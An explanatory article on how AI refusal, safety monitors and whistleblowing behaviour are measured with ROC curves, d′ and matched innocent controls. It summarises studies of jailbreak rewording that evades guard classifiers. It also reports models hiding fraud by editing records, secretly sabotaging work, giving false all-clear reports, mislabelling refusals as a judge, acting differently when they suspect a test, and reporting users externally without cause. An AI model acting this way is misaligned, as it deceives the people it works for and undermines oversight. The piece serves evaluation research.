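score = ln P(unsafe) − ln P(safe).

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a log ratio of ln 9, or about 2.2, and equal probabilities give 0. Guard classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 produce a verdict of this kind.

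The score depends on how the evaluator words the question. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026), seven vision-language models classified the same inputs under 15 wordings of one instruction. For a single input, the standard deviation of the probability of "unsafe" across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaging the 15 probabilities gave better estimates than the best single wording in 13 of 14 model-benchmark combinations. An ROC curve uses only the order of the scores, so it can look good even when the probabilities are badly overconfident.

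An evaluator can also measure how likely a model is to refuse without asking for a verdict, by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used eight such tokens, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I". This score is imperfect because "I" also opens many helpful replies and some refusals begin with a polite sentence.

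Repeated sampling works even when the developer doesn't reveal probabilities. The evaluator sends the same request several times and uses the share of refusals as the score. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight replies to each request, which allows nine possible scores. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies complied, so a request that the model refuses 80% of the time has an 83% chance of counting as answered. The rule suits a study of attackers who can keep trying, but it gives a much lower hit rate than a single reply would.

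The evaluator can also ask the model to rate the harm on a scale, or train a probe. A simple probe averages the model's activations for known harmful prompts and for known harmless ones, then scores a new prompt by which average its activations resemble more.

The share of refusals measures the model's behaviour, while a verdict or rating measures the judgment it gives when asked. A probe's score measures what a classifier can extract from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information. One model could therefore have three different ROC curves for the same set of bookkeepers.

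### A curve from six scores

Suppose a model receives requests from three embezzlers and three honest bookkeepers, and the evaluator records its probability of refusing each request. The table lists the requests from the highest refusal probability to the lowest, with the rates that result from setting the threshold at each probability.

| Request from | Score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
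| Embezzler | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Embezzler | 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Honest bookkeeper | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Embezzler | 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Honest bookkeeper | 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Honest bookkeeper | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve starts at the bottom left. Each embezzler moves it up by a third, and each honest bookkeeper moves it right by a third:

```
Hit rate
  1  |       o-------o-------o
     |       |
 2/3 o-------o
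     |
 1/3 o
     |
  0  o-------+-------+-------+
     0      1/3     2/3      1
          False-alarm rate
```

To find the AUC, the evaluator compares every embezzler with every honest bookkeeper, which makes nine pairs. The embezzlers with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three honest bookkeepers. The embezzler with 0.4 outscores two of them but not the one with 0.6. The embezzler scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a win. The area under the steps is the same: (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1) = 8/9.

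The AUC summarizes performance across every threshold, including many that nobody would use. An operator who accepts no false alarms would catch only two of the three embezzlers here, and the share missed can be far greater on real data. In Karne's study, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 on indirectly worded harmful requests. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, the probe caught 43% of the harmful requests.

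### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A probe would be most useful if a model's activations registered wrongdoing but the model helped anyway, because the probe could then detect what the reply doesn't show. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this happens. They read a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token before the reply. A few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn separate the two positions.

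The researchers looked at cases where the model answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The harmful requests it answered resembled other harmful requests at the earlier point, but resembled harmless requests it answered at the later point. The harmless requests it refused showed the reverse pattern.

This is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Steering along either one made the models refuse harmless instructions. They then added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

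In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. If so, it would favour "No" however the model judged the prompt. The experiment still shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's judgment unchanged.

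Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from the earlier signal. It correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also kept working after further training taught a model to accept harmful requests.

### Why the false-alarm rates must match

All the requests in that comparison were harmful, so 75% and 17.8% are hit rates, and the difference could come from the two monitors' thresholds. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 15 open models from four developers. Their 1,712 harmful prompts were existing requests reworded with slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting past a model's safety training). The 536 benign prompts had either the same jailbreak tactics or a few violent-sounding words.

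At the same false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 caught about 17 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the original Latent Guard. Persuasive framing had pushed Llama Guard 3's scores below its usual threshold without much changing their order. The monitor flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged, yet the framing lowered its AUC by at most 0.03. A lower threshold would have recovered many of those misses. At its own threshold, Latent Guard flagged between 3% and 79% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak tactics, depending on the model.

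A probe can also seem to detect harmful prompts that the model misses because it flags more prompts overall. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on plain harmless prompts, their best-trained linear probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the benign reworded prompts, while the models refused only 4.5% of them.

The researchers compared every monitor with the model's own refusals at an equal false-alarm rate. If a model refused 24 of the 536 benign prompts, they set the monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 24. Whichever method catches more harmful prompts is better at that false-alarm rate, and the comparison does not require normal distributions or equal spreads. The table shows medians over the 15 models.

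| Score | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The signal just before the reply performed best in the table. It detected 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusal, but the median improvement within models was smaller, at 7.4 points. The signal was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

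### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

This result seems to support the idea that models recognise more harm than they act on. But activations just before the reply also contain the model's decision about whether to refuse, so a probe there might detect an upcoming refusal rather than a harmful request. Harm labels alone can't distinguish these explanations, because most of the requests that models refuse are harmful.

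Mishra and colleagues separated them by using disagreements between models. For two models, M and N, this means using only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Suppose the probes on both models measure how harmful the request looks, and rank these prompts in the same order. If M's score is higher for a prompt M refused than for one N refused in 70% of comparisons, N's score will be higher for the prompt N refused in only 30%, because the two figures must add up to 100%.

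If each probe instead follows its own model's decision, both figures can be high. The researchers' statistic is their sum minus one:

Π = AUC of M's score for M's refusals + AUC of N's score for N's refusals − 1.

Add the shares of comparisons in which each score favours its own model's refusals, then subtract 1. The result is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0 for a shared judgment, and would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 if both shares were 80%. One model's general readiness to refuse doesn't make the result positive, because it raises one share and lowers the other.

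On 1,048 prompts chosen to produce varied responses, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability of a refusal opener, which reflects only the model's plan, gave 0.45. On the reworded prompts, the values were 0.05, 0.42 and 0.49 respectively. Latent Guard's signal just before the reply therefore follows each model's decision closely, while its signal at the end of the instruction hardly does.

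One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the instruction but not just before the reply, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the later position, making the same mistake as the model.

The test cannot detect any part of a plan that all the models form for the same prompts, because that part looks like a shared judgment and adds nothing to Π. A low Π is therefore necessary for an independent signal but does not prove independence. The researchers also left two models out of the medians because string matching had mislabelled most of their replies on the disputed prompts.

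### Where the extra hits came from

At a matched false-alarm rate, a monitor can beat refusal only by flagging harmful prompts that the model appears to have answered. Using the medians for the later signal,

gain = (0.68 × 0.18) − (0.32 × 0.06) ≈ 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10.

The first term is the 68% of harmful prompts that counted as answered, of which the monitor flagged 18%. The second is the 32% that counted as refused, of which it missed 6%. (The result differs from 7.4 points because medians taken separately need not combine exactly.)

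A reply counts as "answered" here if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Mishra and colleagues had another language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answered, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in words that weren't on the list. Some of the monitor's measured gain over the model therefore comes from the phrase list counting replies that gave no harmful help as answers.

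Better labels would reduce the gain, but it is unclear by how much, because the 135 replies were a sample of all apparent answers, not just those the monitor had flagged. The researchers read the openings of 12 flagged replies. Two were refusals worded differently, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright. These few replies suggest that better labels might not eliminate the gain.

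Training the linear probe on more examples gives separate evidence that the later signal is a plan. When the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples of each class, the probe's gain just before the reply fell from 8 points to −2.5, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. A probe that detects harm should improve with more examples labelled by harm. The extra labels apparently moved this one away from the contrast between refusing and answering, which had made it useful.

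The same pattern held across all 38 activation readers, the combinations of scoring method, training data and position that the researchers tested. Readers with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain of at most 3 points over refusal. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25, and those at 0.25 or above gained 4 to 10 points. These readers probably do better because they pick up near-refusals that a yes-or-no label discards. They could warn an operator early that the model is inclined to refuse, but they can't check its decision independently. If a persuasive embezzler makes the model fully willing to help, the warning will disappear along with the refusal.

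### The earlier signal and the wording of requests

The signal at the end of the instruction is more independent, but it is weak. In every model, the original Latent Guard had a lower AUC than a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. The word-count classifier had far more training data, but training Latent Guard on the same 2,000 examples of each class raised its median AUC only to 0.65, still below the word-count classifier's 0.75. At the matched false-alarm rate, the two detected almost the same share of harmful prompts, about 24%. The word-count classifier's advantage was therefore mostly at thresholds that would flag many more benign prompts.

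A linear probe on the same activations did better but only roughly matched a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model. On requests framed with persuasive arguments, however, the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of an equally simple embedding classifier, and reliably higher in all 15 models. So the activations can contain useful information that the embeddings lack, although extracting it took thousands of labelled examples.

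The linear probe also seemed to outperform refusal when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with violent-sounding words, catching 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. The probe had learned to ignore alarming words, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak tactics, compared with 4% for refusal.

Karne's study suggests why an internal signal might miss the same requests as the model. The study used 647 harmful requests, each rewritten at three levels of explicitness with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when less explicit, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

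Karne also measured the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. Across the three levels, it averaged 3.1 to 4.9 for requests the model refused, but only 1.2 to 1.5 for those it answered. As far as this signal shows, the model did not fully recognise the harm in the requests it answered. Softer wording weakened both the signal and the model's tendency to refuse.

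Other changes can affect refusal while leaving more of the recognition intact. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary conversation with settings where a model can use software tools. It reports that models kept substantial information about harmfulness in both settings but refused at a different threshold when tools were involved. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it.

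### Probes on same-topic twins

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted a simple probe to harmful and benign prompts from separate collections, then applied it unchanged to 163 matched pairs. Each pair contained a disguised harmful prompt and a benign one with the same topic and a similar form.

| Model | AUC, separate collections | AUC, 163 pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | False alarms at a 95% hit rate |
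|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.590 | 65.6% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.605 | 72.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.690 | 84.7% | 78.5% |

Under the equal-spread model, these AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 4 on the separate collections and only 0.3 to 0.7 on the pairs. The probe ranked most pairs correctly, so it detected some of the difference between twins. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, an operator would have to block at least 78% of the harmless ones.

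Probes trained on the pairs reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.93 on pairs they had not seen, but only 0.66 to 0.78 when Schwarz held out whole batches of generated pairs. A word-based classifier dropped similarly, from about 0.85 to between 0.56 and 0.60. Much of the probes' apparent success therefore probably came from traces of how each batch was written. With thresholds set for a 95% hit rate, the pair-trained probes also blocked 80% to 100% of XSTest's safe questions.

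Activations may contain a better signal than the low figures suggest. In a revised analysis, Schwarz fitted probes to a larger and more varied reference collection, using methods that account for how activations vary together. On a new set of 70 pairs, the two best methods reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97 without training on any of the pairs. They still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless prompts, and caught fewer harmful prompts on the other sets of pairs. A near-perfect AUC on separate collections is therefore poor evidence that a probe can tell an embezzler from an honest bookkeeper, though a better probe may come much closer to doing so.

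### Looking for recognition in the reply

An evaluator without access to a model's activations can look for signs of recognition in the model's output. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, judges separately whether each reply to a harmful request shows awareness of the specific danger and whether it withholds the help.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
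| Danger recognised | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Danger missed | Blind refusal | Deflection |

"Deflection" here includes replies that address only an innocent reading of the request. The table separates a model that identifies the theft and declines from a damaged model that declines without understanding the request. But it counts recognition only when the model states it, so a curt "I can't help with that" counts as a blind refusal even if the model identified the theft. The judgments also cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure false alarms.

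### Models that predict their own refusals

Asking a model whether it would refuse a request seems to be another way to measure its judgment. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
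|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

These values measure how well a model predicts its own refusals, not how well it discriminates harm. A hit here is a predicted refusal followed by a refusal, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal followed by help. Suppose a model refuses every message containing the word "auditor" and predicts this correctly. It would score perfectly on Gondil's test, but it would refuse both the embezzler and the honest bookkeeper, so its d′ for wrongdoing would be zero. Likewise, a negative c means that the model predicts refusal too readily, not that it refuses too readily.

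Llama's exact d′ and c values are also doubtful. They imply that it wrongly predicted a refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered. But on requests it consistently answered, only 68.7% of its predictions were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 31%.

Gondil found that d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests that a model refused inconsistently. Some fall is unavoidable, because no one can reliably predict a reply that varies by chance. Gondil also concludes that models are rarely ambivalent, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. However, most requests had only three versions, so their refusal rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and almost none could have fallen in that range.

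The same data could give a rough measure of harm discrimination. Gondil wrote 50 "edgy but benign" requests and took 50 clearly harmful requests from AdvBench, and the models rated each request's harm from 1 to 5. An evaluator could draw an ROC curve from those ratings, but the two sets are not matched, so a high AUC would be weak evidence of discrimination.

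## Scenario tests with a guilty and an innocent version

Most of the tests so far give a model one request and look at its reply. An agent working through a charity's files, by contrast, must find the ledger entry that matters, decide whether anyone did anything wrong, and then choose whether to carry on, question the bookkeeper, tell the trustees or email the police. Researchers study this with scenarios set in invented organisations, with documents, colleagues and email tools, but some of the best-known scenarios have no innocent version.

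### Reporting rates without an innocent version

The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench in 2025 to see how often models report their users' employers. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the test. The model acts as an internal auditing tool at a drug company and can write logs and send email. Its instructions include "act boldly in service of your values". It then reads one of four documents about concealed deaths in a drug trial, and a second model searches the logs for attempts to contact a government agency or the media.

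Under these instructions, the models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok 3 mini contacted the government in every run, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

All four documents are incriminating, and Willison describes no innocent version. A model that emailed a regulator about everything would therefore have a 100% reporting rate, just as a model that refused everything would have a 100% refusal rate on a test with only harmful requests. The documents also contain heavy hints alongside the fraud, such as plans to destroy evidence and a hunt for a whistleblower. A model that reacted only to the hints would score as well as one that understood the trial data.

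SnitchBench doesn't count messages sent inside the company as reports. When Willison gave o4-mini all four documents at once, it emailed the company's compliance chief and general counsel but nobody outside. That run would be scored as no report, although the model had found the fraud and told people who could act on it.

### Two controls that seem to disagree

Anthropic tested an innocent version in October 2025, when it released Petri, a tool in which one model builds a simulated organisation around the model under test and another model scores the result. The researchers gave seven models routine jobs, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing among the files. They then removed one feature of the scenario at a time.

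| Feature removed | Effect on the whistleblowing score |
|---|---|
| The model's freedom to act on its own | Lowest or near-lowest score for every model |
| The leaders' involvement | A smaller drop that varied between models |
| The wrongdoing itself | A smaller drop that varied between models |
| "Chekhov's gun" | The smallest drop |

The last of these names comes from the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic had applied it to a model's possible tendency to use all the information it receives.

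Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original scenario, about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25, and its score fell below 0.05 when it didn't have the freedom to act. These scores are averages of a judge's ratings, not the proportion of runs, so they can't be used to calculate d′.

In some innocent versions, the organisation was releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets, and models sometimes tried to report even this. Anthropic suggests that they may respond more to familiar story patterns than to harm. But the scores did fall when the wrongdoing was removed, so it had some effect. Removing the models' freedom to act had a larger effect, but this changes whether reporting is part of the model's role, which is closer to moving a threshold than to changing the evidence.

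Aditya and Gerson got a much cleaner result in a 2026 study of "model incrimination", their term for investigating why a model did something suspicious. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The files included a legal review showing that the company's main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this or raised concerns in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to 0%.

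The two results would be compatible even if the models and definitions of whistleblowing were the same. A mundane legal review contains nothing to report, so the 0% rules out only indiscriminate reporting. Anthropic's clean-water version removed the harm but kept the rest of the suspicious story, so it tested whether models could tell a real offence from something that merely resembled one, and Kimi K2.5 might fail that test too.

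In another of Aditya and Gerson's conditions, removing the ethically troubling content reduced disclosure only to 35%. The file still contained legal and financial reasons for the model to warn investors, so this condition is not a harder control and the 35% is not a false-alarm rate.

### Defendants who looked guilty

Criminal acquittals provide real innocent cases that look suspicious, since a prosecutor thought each defendant worth charging. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) gave models the facts from criminal judgments and asked for a verdict. Those facts tend to follow the prosecution's account. A guilty verdict is a hit if the defendant was guilty and a false alarm if not.

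Two of their three collections contain innocent cases made by rewriting real cases. The third has 3,412 judgments from South Korean courts, including real acquittals. To counter "guilty bias", the researchers have the same model also play a defence lawyer, who argues for reasonable doubt at each step of the judgment. The table compares this method with a version that follows the same legal steps without a lawyer. H and FA are percentages, and d′ and c come from Jeong and Lee's error rates.

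| Cases and model | No lawyer: H / FA | d′ | c | Lawyer: H / FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.1 / 53.2 | 1.68 | −0.92 | 66.1 / 10.7 | 1.66 | +0.41 |
| Real, Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.0 / 84.5 | 0.27 | −1.15 | 68.7 / 16.7 | 1.45 | +0.24 |
| Real, Gemma-2-9B | 98.8 / 90.2 | 0.98 | −1.78 | 63.9 / 29.9 | 0.88 | +0.09 |
| Real, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 / 36.7 | 0.46 | +0.11 | 81.0 / 46.4 | 0.97 | −0.39 |

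On the rewritten cases, the defence lawyer made Qwen much less willing to convict but no better at telling guilty from innocent. Gemma changed in the same way on the real cases. Qwen seemed to discriminate better on the real cases. The slope between its two operating points was 0.40, somewhat below the range measured elsewhere. Llama became more willing to convict, the opposite of a defence lawyer's intended effect, although its d′ also rose.

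Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as shifting the decision boundary, making verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". One of their checks suggests that the lawyer can also make the system worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. On the second rewritten collection, Qwen with the full system convicted 78.4% of the guilty and 23.2% of the innocent, for a d′ of 1.52. When they removed only the lawyer, it convicted 98.0% of the guilty and 38.8% of the innocent, for a d′ of 2.34.

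The researchers justify favouring acquittal by the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By the formula for the best threshold, if half the defendants are guilty, Qwen's threshold on the rewritten cases with the lawyer is best when a false conviction is about twice as bad as a false acquittal. The maxim's ratio of ten to one, taken literally, would require a c of about 1.4. At that threshold, Qwen would convict about 1% of the innocent but only 29% of the guilty. To apply that ratio without acquitting most of the guilty, a court would need a judge that better distinguishes the guilty from the innocent.

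Testing on real acquittals also revealed a weakness of invented ones. An earlier system, trained on rewritten innocent cases, had a d′ of 1.93 on cases from the same source but −0.95 on the Korean judgments, where it convicted 82.9% of the innocent and 49.9% of the guilty. Jeong and Lee attribute this to artificial signs of innocence that the system had learned from the rewrites. The change of country and legal system may also have contributed, because the rewritten cases are Chinese. Real acquittals are imperfect too, since a court may acquit a guilty person whose guilt the prosecution couldn't prove.

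### Evidence the agent never opened

Jeong and Lee give models all the relevant facts at once, but an agent has to look for them. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 tasks in which a teammate falsifies or hides a result and asks the model to go along. The model passes if it reports the facts to the person responsible. All five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%.

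That score comes only from the guilty version. Each task also has a baseline version with a well-behaved teammate. The researchers could use it to measure false-alarm rates, but they instead use it to measure how much performance drops when a teammate causes trouble. In two failed runs elsewhere in the results, a model alleged misconduct that had not happened. Both runs used versions with a real problem, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would accuse a blameless team.

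In a follow-up, each teammate submitted some code and a test log, and one had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. In 53 of 72 runs with sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and gave a false all-clear for every log. Across several versions of the task, the five flagship models reported the deletion in all 186 runs where they opened the altered log and in none of the 138 where they did not.

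These misses are failures of search, which better judgment would not fix, but a d′ calculated from the reporting rates would combine them with failures of judgment. Incomplete search can also cause false alarms, as when a model misses the trustees' letter. The evaluator should therefore record which documents the model opened. Counting only the runs in which it opened the decisive document does not fully separate search from judgment, because a model may open more files when it is already suspicious. A second set of runs that gives the model the document directly would measure its judgment separately.

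### Crossing guilt with suspicion

A bland control changes both the facts and the tone of a scenario. To separate their effects, an evaluator can write four versions of the same case. For example, the charity's files in all four versions could show a transfer of £30,000, a letter from the trustees approving a transfer to the reserve account, and a plan to announce a new building on Friday.

| | Neutral framing | Suspicious framing |
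|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing | The money went to the bookkeeper's own account | The same, with a note asking a colleague to keep it quiet until Friday |
| No wrongdoing | The money went to the reserve account | The same, with the same note |

Only the name on the receiving account determines guilt. The note looks bad, but the announcement gives it an innocent explanation. Petri's ablations removed the wrongdoing and the suggestive cues separately, but not together.

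Suppose an imaginary model reports the bookkeeper at these rates:

| Framing | Guilty version | Innocent version | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | +0.90 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Comparing only the suspicious guilty version with the neutral innocent one would give rates of 80% and 2%, and a d′ of 2.90. This is higher than the d′ under either framing because it counts the model's reaction to the note as detection of wrongdoing.

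The full design also shows that the note does more than lower the model's threshold for reporting. A lower threshold alone would have raised false reports from 2% to about 7% as the hit rate rose from 60% to 80%. False reports actually rose to 50%, so the model is treating the note as evidence of theft and giving the name on the account too little weight.

The model's instructions should be identical in all four versions, since Petri's results suggest that the model's freedom to act affects reporting more than anything else in the scenario. An evaluator can measure the effect of that freedom by rerunning all four versions with different instructions. The design also needs scenarios set in many different organisations, rather than repeated runs of the same charity scenario.

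### Whom the model tells

A scenario test can score private concerns, internal reports and external reports separately. A single reporting rate counts a question to the bookkeeper the same as a call to the police. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) divides responses more finely. In that study, models rate a doctor who discovers a colleague's false billing and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

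The recipient can greatly change the result. When Aditya and Gerson changed only the email's recipient in their scenario, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance to the board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. A test with only one recipient would have given a very incomplete picture of this model.

Whether a response is correct also depends on the channel the model uses. Asking the honest bookkeeper about a suspicious note is sensible and should not count as a false alarm, but reporting her to the police is a serious one. The evaluator should decide before the test which responses are acceptable in each version, and keep separate hit and false-alarm rates for internal and external reports. A model may also use several channels in one run, so recording only the most drastic would hide whether it tried the others first.

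The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude first told Anthropic's leaders that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Telling the leaders was an ordinary internal report, but the coaching encouraged her to go around them. Whether the coaching counts as a false alarm depends on whether the leaders were hiding a failure or had made a defensible decision, so the scenario's author has to settle that in advance.

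The same model can fail in opposite ways on the same facts. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at Marcus's request. In another, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer and warned investors against his instructions. The researchers think the model should refuse, partly because it could be mistaken about his guilt.

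One test measured how often each model tampered with records to hide evidence against Marcus. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Marcus is guilty in every run, though he tells the model that the payment line is left over from a planning exercise. In an innocent version, this would be true and deleting the line would be ordinary tidying. The test has no such version, so the results don't show whether Sonnet 4.6 recognised the fraud or is reluctant to edit any financial record.

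Code can check whether an email in these runs went to an outside address, but evaluators often ask a model to classify the whole transcript. A model judge can mislabel transcripts when it is told how its labels will be used. Lynch and colleagues gave model judges transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly labelled 74.4% of the refusals as compliance when told that transcripts labelled as non-compliant would be used to discourage such behaviour in future models, compared with 3.3% when the stated consequence was reversed. Evaluators should therefore not tell a judge how its labels will be used.

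### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a scenario as a test than when it treats the files as real. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that models can often detect a test from artificial details. An add-on to Petri now runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in actual use.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 behaved nearly identically in runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and runs where it did not. They distinguish noticing that a situation is artificial from working out what the test measures and adjusting to it. Only the second lets the model improve its score. However, in every experiment, fewer than 10% of runs mentioned a possible test, and a model may suspect one without mentioning it.

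Other models are more likely to suspect a test. In a scenario about sabotage, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion affected how often it did so.

The greatest danger in measuring discrimination is that one version is easier to recognize as a test than the other. A folder documenting hidden deaths and shredded evidence looks more like a test than a folder of routine invoices. If suspicion makes a model report more often, this difference will raise the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, and d′ will be too high. Making the innocent versions look equally suspicious reduces this problem. The evaluator should also compare how often the model mentions a test in each of the four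 versions.

Making a scenario more realistic can also change other features that affect the model's behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios by adding specific names and places, making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler, and removing language implying that nobody was supervising the model. The last change may also alter how much freedom the scenario seems to give the model. A lower reporting rate after such a revision could therefore reflect a higher threshold for reporting as well as a more convincing scenario, so the guilty and innocent versions need the same revisions before anyone compares them.

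## Thresholds and error rates in deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far contain similar numbers of harmful and benign cases. On a public service, nearly every request is benign, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more wrong flags than right ones.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier flags 800 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign requests, or 9,990. Only 800 of its 10,790 flags are right, about 7%. This share is called precision:

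precision = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × FA].

In the next table, the hit rate stays at 80% and only the false-alarm rate changes. The first row uses model B's rates from the earlier examples.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 800 | 149,850 | 0.5% | 1.88 |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% | 3.17 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% | 3.93 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% | 4.56 |

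Each row of this table describes a better classifier than the row above, so an operator can't move down the table by raising the threshold. If the classifier with a d′ of 3.17 raised its threshold until it flagged 0.1% of benign requests, its hit rate would fall to 53% (assuming equal spreads) and its precision would be 35%, not 44%. Catching more harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate barely raises precision. Even a classifier that caught every harmful request at a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 9%.

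Precision also depends on the base rate, which operators rarely know. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the original classifier's precision would drop from 7% to 0.8%, even though it would discriminate just as well.

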